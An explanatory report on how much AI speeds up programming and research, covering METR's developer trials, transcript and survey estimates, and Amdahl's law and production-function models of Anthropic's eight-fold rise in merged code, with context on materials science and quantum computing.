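# How much AI speeds up software development and research, and what that means for materials science and quantum computing

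## What it means for AI to speed up research and development

Research and development (R&D) is the work of discovering something new and turning it into a product or method that people use. Most of it depends on software. Even a chemistry laboratory needs programs to simulate compounds, run instruments and analyse measurements. AI systems now write much of the code in many organisations, and they have begun to search for new compounds, plan experiments and prove theorems. Many users report that they work faster, but this does not necessarily mean that new technology reaches the world sooner. Whether AI speeds up R&D therefore depends on what one is timing.

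### Uplift, cycle time and acceleration

"Speed-up" covers three quantities. Uplift is the factor by which a person or team gets more done per hour with AI than without it. Cycle time is the time from starting a piece of work to having it in use. Acceleration is the factor by which a whole project, organisation or field progresses faster than before.

A hypothetical battery laboratory shows how uplift on one task can be much larger than the acceleration of the whole path. The laboratory needs 50 weeks to get from an idea for an electrode to a working cell that the next project can build on. Writing simulation and analysis software takes its programmer 4 of those weeks. With AI it takes 2, so uplift on the programming is 2. Cycle time falls only from 50 weeks to 48, or by 4%, because the furnace and the charging tests take as long as before. If a better battery requires five such projects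 in a row, followed by 250 weeks of factory trials, the whole path falls from 500 weeks to 490, an acceleration of 1.02. The programmer can use the free weeks for other work, which may well be valuable, but that does not by itself produce the better battery any sooner.

The word "uplift" alone has more than one meaning. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), at one hour each. AI halves the time each pull request takes but doesn't speed up the documents. The original day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks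 is 12/8, a gain of 50%.

An employer would care most about uplift in value, which under simplifying assumptions lies between those two figures. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The range widens as AI improves at one kind of task. In a hypothetical example from METR, the time needed for a pull request drops from five hours to one, and the gain is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. People shift towards tasks that have become quicker, including some they would never have done before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". An engineer who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour, instead of two working weeks by hand, can truthfully report an eighty-fold speed-up even if the dashboard has little value.

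Estimates for a whole economy can go wrong in a similar way. METR discusses a 2025 calculation by Tamkin and McCrory, who found that people regularly use the chatbot Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that using it cuts the time those tasks take by about 80%. That gives an overall gain of roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. METR thinks this figure is probably too high, because people choose which requests to send to a chatbot, and a five-fold speedup on those may not hold for other work in the same category.

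Counting output does not solve the problem, because very different speedups can produce the same increase in output. In a note on researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, METR (2026) considers an eight-fold rise in the amount of code they produce. AI could have made coding at least 23 times faster if additional code was worth little, or sped it up much less if additional code was worth a lot.

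Measuring acceleration requires a unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures AI progress in "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power an older model would have needed, with the algorithms of its day, to match a newer one. A model with twice the computing power and algorithms that need half as much counts as a four-fold increase. Three-fold acceleration means that effective compute multiplies by as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress in materials science is harder to measure, because a list of predicted crystals can grow a hundredfold in a year without any of them going into industrial production.

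### The stages of a project

In a software project, somebody specifies what the program should do and a programmer writes it. Colleagues review the code, the team tests it and releases it to users, and somebody maintains it for as long as people use it. In a research project, researchers choose a question, propose an answer, build what they need to test it, run the test, interpret the result and, if all goes well, put it to use. In both kinds of project, a failed test can send the team back to the beginning.

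| Stage of research | Example in materials science | Example in quantum computing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Can a battery do without cobalt? | Can a chip hold its quantum state for longer? |
| Propose | Calculate which crystals might serve | Design a new circuit |
| Build | Mix and heat a sample | Fabricate the chip and cool it |
| Test | Charge and discharge a cell many times | Run known operations and count the errors |
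| Interpret | Work out why the capacity fades | Work out where the errors come from |
| Put to use | Manufacture it by the tonne | Run a calculation that somebody needs |

Researchers use AI more in some stages of their work than in others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses its own tools, sorts its researchers' use of AI into six phases drawn up by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of experiments. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the AI produced. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

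*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) suggests a maximum speedup for each task in a biomedical project. With the most capable AI the study considers, the maximum is about 100-fold each for interpreting results, preparing the manuscript and publication, though the publication figure assumes that journals and reviewers adapt too.

Tests of AI skill tend to cover the middle of a project, after someone has defined the question and before anyone relies on the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about AI research, where people have to manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

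### How AI enters the work

The simplest form of AI assistance is code completion, in which a model suggests the next few lines as the programmer types. With chat, a person describes a problem, reads the reply and decides what to do with it, so the person still sets the pace of the work. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code editor or a simulator, to carry out a task with many steps. It consists of a model and a surrounding program called the scaffold. The model picks an action, such as running a test, and the scaffold executes it and returns the result. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of budget. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully.

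Agents can also work in teams. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, describes giving a set of charts to one orchestrator agent, which started other agents, instructed them and relayed their results. The agents did in minutes what would have taken Mollick hours. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, though running time indicates little about how much of the output was good.

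Science also has specialised models, which learn from scientific data and produce outputs other than prose or code. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. Specialised models can also be combined with language models, as in ElementsClaw, an agent for finding superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) that had screened 2.4 million structures by July 2026.

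As of late 2026, the best AI agents can finish software tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to METR's latest tests (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). In October, agents working without help completed 46% of the real assignments from OpenAI's researchers that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, 2026, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*). Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgment. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

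### Materials science and quantum computing

Materials scientists look for substances with better properties than the ones in use, such as lighter and stronger alloys, semiconductors that waste less power, and electrodes that store more charge. A material's properties depend on which elements it contains, how its atoms are arranged, and how the maker heats, cools or presses it. The number of combinations is enormous, so trial and error is slow. A material with good properties must also hold up in practical use. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (Zhan 詹, 2026), a Guangming Daily article on whether AI will replace materials scientists, quotes the chemist Jürgen Caro on metal-organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals. Chemists already have more than 100,000 of these structures. Caro thinks they need to make existing ones withstand moisture, impurities and repeated use, and that another 100,000 would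 not help with that. Such demands are partly why a material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from discovery to engineering use.

A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of physical objects, such as superconducting circuits or trapped atoms. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit is always one or the other. Each of the two values has a number called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of getting that value when somebody reads the qubit. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, or about a quadrillion for 50 qubits. But reading the qubits gives only one string of 0s and 1s, so a quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel. Researchers know how to do that with a large advantage over ordinary computers only for certain problems, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers.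 The obstacle is noise from stray heat, electromagnetic fields and slightly wrong control signals, which disturbs the qubits. If each operation fails independently once in 1,000 times, a calculation of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 operations about once in 22,000 attempts. Many useful calculations would need far more operations than that, so engineers are working on error correction, which encodes one protected qubit in several physical ones.

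A breakthrough in materials science means a material in use that outperforms its rivals. In quantum computing, it means a machine that does useful work no ordinary computer can do. These definitions exclude results that may be real advances but don't give anyone a better battery or a new catalyst, such as a promising crystal on a list of candidates or a quantum computer that beats ordinary computers on a problem nobody needed to solve.

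The definition also helps reconcile two remarks in Zhan's article. Jeffrey Snyder of Northwestern University says that an alloy which might once have taken 20 years to develop may now take six months to three years. Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, says that he has seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery in the past five or six years. Both can be right, because Snyder is talking about the time to develop one alloy and Novoselov about the results of a field. Neither remark is a measurement. A newly developed alloy may also still be years away from use in an aircraft or a power station.

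### Trials and self-reports

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be similar on average in skill and difficulty, so a difference in results beyond what chance would produce comes from the AI. Simply comparing users with non-users is less reliable, because the people who take up AI first may have been faster to begin with.

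Self-reports are weaker evidence, because someone who has just finished a job with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. People can easily remember the code that appeared in seconds and forget the afternoon they spent correcting it. Respondents may also be estimating different quantities. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, raised their own productivity by a factor of roughly 4, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers likely overstated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is not publicly clear what the number measures. If people completed new tasks 4 times faster, the value of their work could still rise by much less.

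Trials can also become unreliable. METR (2026) found that this had happened to its newer experiment with software developers, mainly because more and more of them declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refuse may well be the people AI helps most, in which case the trial understates AI's effect.

Nobody can run a trial on a whole field in which half of the world's materials scientists work without AI for a decade. To measure acceleration, researchers mostly have to compare the pace of an organisation or field with its own past, when other things were different too. For example, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. They were using far more AI, but they also had far more computing power.

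## Experiments on how much AI speeds up programming

### Early trials of code completion

Early trials of AI for programmers tested GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that became generally available in June 2022. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, in JavaScript. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), which summarizes the controlled evidence, reports that those with an AI assistant finished 55.8% faster. This means they took 55.8% less time, so a 100-minute job would take about 44 minutes, a speedup factor of about 2.3 (1/0.442).

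That is a large effect, but the job was small and clearly specified. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that a basic HTTP server is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the model's training data. The programmers' code also only had to pass some automatic tests, and many teams require more than that. In March 2026 METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark. In other trials with artificial tasks, Paradis and colleagues (2024) measured a 21% speedup inside a company, and Weber and colleagues (2024) found that programmers with AI met 65% more of their task requirements in a given time.

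Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work in three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Among 4,867 developers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most. The effect differed between firms. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

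AI can inflate the output that these experiments count. For example, a developer who splits one change into two smaller pull requests doubles the count without doing more work. The eight-fold rise in code at Anthropic may be inflated in the same way. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also cites a study by Demirer and colleagues (2026) in which the gains were smaller for projects and releases than for commits, the individual changes that developers record.

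### A trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial with real tasks and a measure that extra code could not inflate. They recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

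Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers usually recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including the time spent on changes that reviewers requested. They received $150 an hour.

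Between February and June 2025 the developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours on average. The researchers divided the expected completion time with AI by the expected time without it, and found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown, but its size is uncertain. The 19% estimate gives a speed factor of 1/1.19, or 0.84.

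The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts developers made before the coin flips. The 19% estimate corrects for this.

The developers did not notice that they had become slower. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have taken 119 minutes and believed they had taken 80. Experts also wrongly expected AI to save time. The researchers described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and the machine-learning specialists 38%.

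The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would lengthen or shorten them. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not (1 would be a perfect match in relative terms).

### Why AI may have slowed them down

To see where the time went, Becker and colleagues labelled developers' activities in 143 hours of screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. They kept 84 hours, from 74 tasks, for the analysis. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. The share of time they were idle also rose somewhat. Checking and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

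The researchers examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it did not help. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. They slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. These explanations are more speculative than the study's main result, because 246 tasks are too few to measure effects reliably in many subgroups.

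Several objections to the trial concern how the developers used AI. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so they might have needed more practice. But those with earlier experience slowed down by a similar amount, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use, though gains after hundreds of hours remain possible. Some developers said they used AI more than usual because of the experiment, but they slowed down about as much as the others.

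The extra time does not seem to have gone into more thorough work, which would have made it less of a loss. Developers did write 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. But those who said their tasks had grown in scope saw less slowdown. The researchers also found that pull requests were of similar quality in both groups, and that reviewers' comments took about as long to deal with.

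One of the 16 developers maintains a browser engine written in JavaScript, and did 19 tasks for the trial on weekends in March and April 2025. When the agent wrote tests, it kept breaking the project's conventions despite many examples in neighbouring folders, so the developer had to check its work continually and refine the prompt. It was also poor at turning web standards into code, and one model repeatedly added a constant that was not in the current standard. The developer found it more fun to have the agent do repetitive work than to type it out, but did not think it was faster. If this was common, people may have thought they were working faster because the work was less tedious.

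The same developer had expected one performance problem to take 30 minutes, but it took more than four hours with AI. This case alone is weak evidence about AI's effect, so the trial needed many tasks. The problem might have taken even longer without AI, and other forecasts were too high.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time. They also asked developers to break up any task that would take more than two hours, so the trial did not test whether AI helps with much longer ones. The tools in the trial are now old, and even in 2025 they thought more reliable AI could speed up the same developers on the same projects.

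### The follow-up experiment

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten developers from the first trial took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and less mature ones. METR reported the results in February 2026, with data on more than 800 tasks. The method was nearly the same, but METR lowered the developers' pay to $50 an hour.

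AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% among returning developers, a speed factor of 1.22 (1/0.82), and by an estimated 4% among new developers, a factor of 1.04. The confidence intervals for both reductions include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed factor | Interval as speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
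| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers now refused to do about half of their tasks without AI. One participant compared working without AI to crossing the city on foot after getting used to Uber. The lower pay probably contributed to the refusals.

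Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can miss a real speedup if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps. For example, a hypothetical developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, four of them take half an hour and the other six still take two hours, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a 30% saving. But if the developer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no effect. The coin flip cannot correct for this, because it only makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit.

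Developers also left some tasks unfinished after random assignment. They were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of these tasks. If they mainly gave up on slow tasks, the average time recorded without AI was too short, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

Timing tasks also became harder, because some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends another 10 instructing it and checking the result, the task could count as 10 minutes of work or 50. This mattered less in the first trial, because developers mostly worked alongside the AI on one task.

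METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound, although the missing people and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. It also believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, though it calls its data very weak evidence for how much more.

The data also hint that AI helped more with some tasks than with others. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a substantial saving, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain the most. If withheld tasks resemble those with high predicted savings, including them would raise the average. Still, 12% is far below the ten-fold saving in the example of the 20-hour task. The gap could be because the most suitable tasks are missing from the data or because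 developers still overestimate how much AI helps them, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

METR has considered assigning each person to work either always or never with AI, so that nobody could choose tasks based on whether AI was allowed. But even more people might then refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size. A shorter and better-paid experiment might persuade more people to accept the rules. Researchers can also set the task themselves, as Peng and colleagues did, but the work is then less like what the developers normally do.

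### A comparison between two models

People are easier to recruit if everyone gets AI and only the model differs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this approach. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and asked them all to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Such a script trains an existing AI model further on new data, so the task is closer to AI research than to ordinary software maintenance.

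Participants had eight hours of active human time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times (8/4.4).

That is the gain from using a newer model instead of an older one. It doesn't measure the gain over working without AI, which could be larger or smaller. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast on this task as they are without AI, Fable 5 makes them about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead slows them to 0.84 times their speed without AI, as the tools of early 2025 did in the first trial, Fable 5 makes them about 1.5 times as fast.

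A 1.8-fold speedup also need not mean a much better result. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 30 in their first four hours, and to 29 in the next four. If people with the newer model get to 29 minutes after 4.4 hours, they are 1.8 times faster by this measure, although the other group's script was almost as good by then. The same factor would matter more on a task where progress continues steadily. The measure also counts active human time, so it may leave out hours in which an agent or a test run continues by itself, and the saving in labour can differ from the saving in cycle time.

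A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes that experts estimate how long a set of tasks would take a person without AI, and that engineers then do the tasks with the latest agents. One example is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs JavaScript code, which might take 80 hours by hand. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. Nobody would have to work without AI, but any error in the time estimates would carry over directly into the measured speedup.

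### Transcripts of coding agents

Coding agents save a transcript of each session, so researchers can also estimate time savings without running an experiment. Amy Deng of METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. To estimate how long each person had worked, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents.

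A language model then read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. The estimate excluded work on setting up the agents and trivial bugs that the agents had introduced and then fixed. Dividing this estimate by the time each person had actually spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13.

Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work that the person would otherwise have skipped. The staff also tended to specialise, so they would have done their tasks faster than a generic engineer. And they did not use the agent for everything. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings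 does 20 hours' worth of work in eight. That is an uplift of 2.5 on new tasks, but only 1.6 on old tasks if the person already split the day evenly between coding and meetings before using AI.

The language model's estimates are another source of error. METR checked them against only 34 human estimates, and they were typically within a factor of two or three of these. The model mostly gave longer times than the humans. When Deng asked several staff members how much faster they had been on particular days, they all gave lower figures than the transcript estimates. So self-reports can be lower than another measure, even though they were much too high in the 2025 trial. No comparison group worked without AI, so it is unclear whether the self-reports or the transcript estimates were more accurate.

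In the transcripts, the person with the highest savings factor had an average of at least 2.3 main agents working at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running several agents at once may therefore increase the savings, and Deng thinks that trials in which people do one task at a time may understate what AI can do. But the comparison covers only seven people, and the extra tasks may be worth less.

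### Surveys and the many meanings of productivity

A survey can include people who would never join a trial. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026, and the median self-reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4-fold and two-fold. Respondents expected the gain to grow. The survey distinguished value, meaning what the respondent, their team or its leadership would find valuable, from speed, meaning how long tasks took. METR also asked how much people spent on AI tools and what payment they would accept to give them up.

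METR itself sees reasons to doubt the size of the reported effect. But we can't simply use the error from the 2025 trial to correct the figure, because that error came from 16 people who used other tools and judged time rather than value.

The wider literature has similar problems. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers of productivity and related outcomes, such as the number of commits or how satisfied developers felt. A typical paper used only about five. Even task completion time was measured differently, with some researchers recording seconds or minutes and others asking developers to rate on a scale whether they had become faster. The reviewers concluded that they could not combine the results into an average effect, so they compared only whether each finding was positive,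 negative, mixed or neutral.

Most reported effects were positive, but Wittig and colleagues found considerably more neutral and negative results among objective measurements and statistical tests than among opinions. The wording of questions may partly explain the difference, because it can hide a slowdown. A developer who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity might mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse. In addition, 34 of the 45 papers collected data only once, which makes it hard to see how people's work changes as they learn to use the tools.

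The review also shows that researchers know little about why results differ. In the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, Wittig and colleagues counted 44 factors that might influence the effect of AI, but 21 came from a single paper and only six appeared in more than one paper. Developers who had used the tools before mostly did better with them, and gains tended to be smaller on complex tasks. Junior developers seemed to benefit more than senior ones, as in the experiments by Cui and colleagues. Results for senior developers conflict. Some papers found smaller gains, others found no significant effect or a decline, and one found that only experienced developers benefited.

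## How a faster step changes the speed of the whole

Making programming twice as fast speeds up the whole project, but by less than a factor of two, as in the battery laboratory example. The overall speedup depends on programming's share of the project's time and on what people do with the hours they save.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest calculation comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued against building computers from many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and this work could not be split among processors. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third. That limited the computer to five to seven times the speed of a single processor, however many processors it had.

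Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but computer scientists now write the argument as

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here S is the speedup of the whole, f is the share of the original time spent on the affected step, and s is the speedup of that step. The denominator is the new total time as a fraction of the old one. The other steps still take 1 − f, and the faster step takes f/s.

Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the original time, a speedup of 1.18. If coding becomes instant, the project takes 0.70 of the original time, so the speedup can't exceed 1.43. In the hypothetical battery laboratory, where programming took 4 of 50 weeks, the maximum speedup is 50/46, or 1.09.

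The formula assumes the steps happen one after another. If the programmer writes the analysis software while the furnace is running, faster programming may not shorten the project at all. The formula also assumes the other steps take as long as before. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, human code review became a bottleneck at the company as staff produced more code. If review takes 10% of the example project's time and then takes 50% longer because there is more code to read, doubling the speed of coding gives a speedup of 1.11 instead of 1.18.

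### Shifting time to what has become cheap

Amdahl's law can also understate the gain, because it assumes the work stays the same. In METR's terms, it gives the uplift on old tasks. But when code takes less effort to write, a researcher may simulate ten designs instead of two, or write a program to answer a question that used to take a week of reading.

Economists model such choices with a production function, a formula for the output that people get from given amounts of different inputs. The most common one is called Cobb-Douglas:

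Y = c^b × o^(1−b)

Y is research output, c is the amount of code, o is the amount of all other work, and b is the share of time that coding took before AI. Each amount is a multiple of its level before AI, so Y starts at 1. If the amount of code grows by a factor M and other work stays the same, the uplift in value is

U = M^b

In this model, people keep spending the same share of their time on coding however fast it gets, so doubling coding speed doubles the amount of code. With b = 0.3, the uplift is 2^0.3, or 1.23, slightly more than the 1.18 from Amdahl's law. If coding becomes ten times faster, the uplift is 2.00, compared with 1.37 from Amdahl's law.

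How large the gain can get depends on how well code can replace other work. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), makes this adjustable:

Y = (b × c^ρ + (1−b) × o^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how strongly people respond to a change in cost. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, they produce about σ% more of it relative to other work. A low σ suits things that people need together, like left and right shoes, and a high σ suits things that can replace each other, like butter and margarine. If people divide their time in the best possible way and AI makes coding s times faster, the uplift is

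U = (b × s^(σ−1) + (1−b))^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. For a project in which coding takes 30% of the time, it gives these uplifts:

| σ | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.23 | 2.00 | no limit |
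| 2 | 1.30 | 3.70 | no limit |

So the choice of model makes little difference when AI doubles coding speed, but a large difference once AI makes coding ten times faster.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers on average merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024, when output per engineer was flat. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

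In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this implies for research as a whole. Kwa assumed that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding, roughly the median of the values that people Kwa asked found reasonable. With b = 0.5, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8, from faster coding alone. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would be about 3.2.

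Changing the elasticity barely affects the result, because Kwa starts from the amount of code rather than the speed of coding. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time on it as it gets faster. So if they produced eight times as much code, coding must have become far more than eight times faster, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, and a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount.

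| σ | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the uplift is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is about 7.4, close to 8. If engineers had merged 30 times as much code rather than 8, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 with σ = 0.5 and 8.5 with σ = 2.

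The share of time spent coding matters more. In the Cobb-Douglas model, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

Kwa also argues that the eight-fold rise rules out a very low elasticity. With σ = 0, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding were instant, they could at most double their other work by spending all their time on it, so they would only need twice as much code. With σ = 0.3, they would now be coding for 3.5% of their time, which Kwa finds implausible. But this argument assumes that they divide their time in the way that best advances research, and they might be writing more code than their research needs.

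### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Anthropic says the eight-fold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa estimates that AI made the code in finished pull requests 1.83 times as long, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57, based on ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who did tasks both with and without AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eight-fold rise would shrink to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1.

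Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer models would have to be much wordier than earlier ones to explain this rise, and Kwa has heard that they are not.

Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. At METR, for example, people have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The CES formula partly accounts for this, since with a low elasticity each additional piece of code is worth much less than the last. Kwa also tried a model in which AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code, and got an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. Also correcting for wordiness lowers this to between 1.8 and 2.1.

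Researchers may also spend more time coding because it has become more pleasant. This would break the assumption that they use their time where it helps research most. Kwa expects the problem to get worse as coding gets faster, but doesn't estimate by how much.

Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, finds a two-fold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave only about 2.7 times as much useful code, for an uplift of 1.6. Rush also questions who the average covers, because Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months.

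Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similarly low guess of about 1.55 for the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, with little confidence in its precision. Choosing between 1.6 and 2.5 requires knowing how much the extra code is worth, which a count of lines does not measure.

### Time saved on work that nobody would have done

When AI makes some tasks faster, people shift towards them. This task substitution makes the value of the extra work hard to judge. The time AI saves on "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have spent the time to do without AI, overstates the gain.

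Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) report in *Formal Uplift* that one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app in a single attempt. Building them by hand would have taken months. That person had built essentially no such apps before, which suggests that they were not worth months of work.

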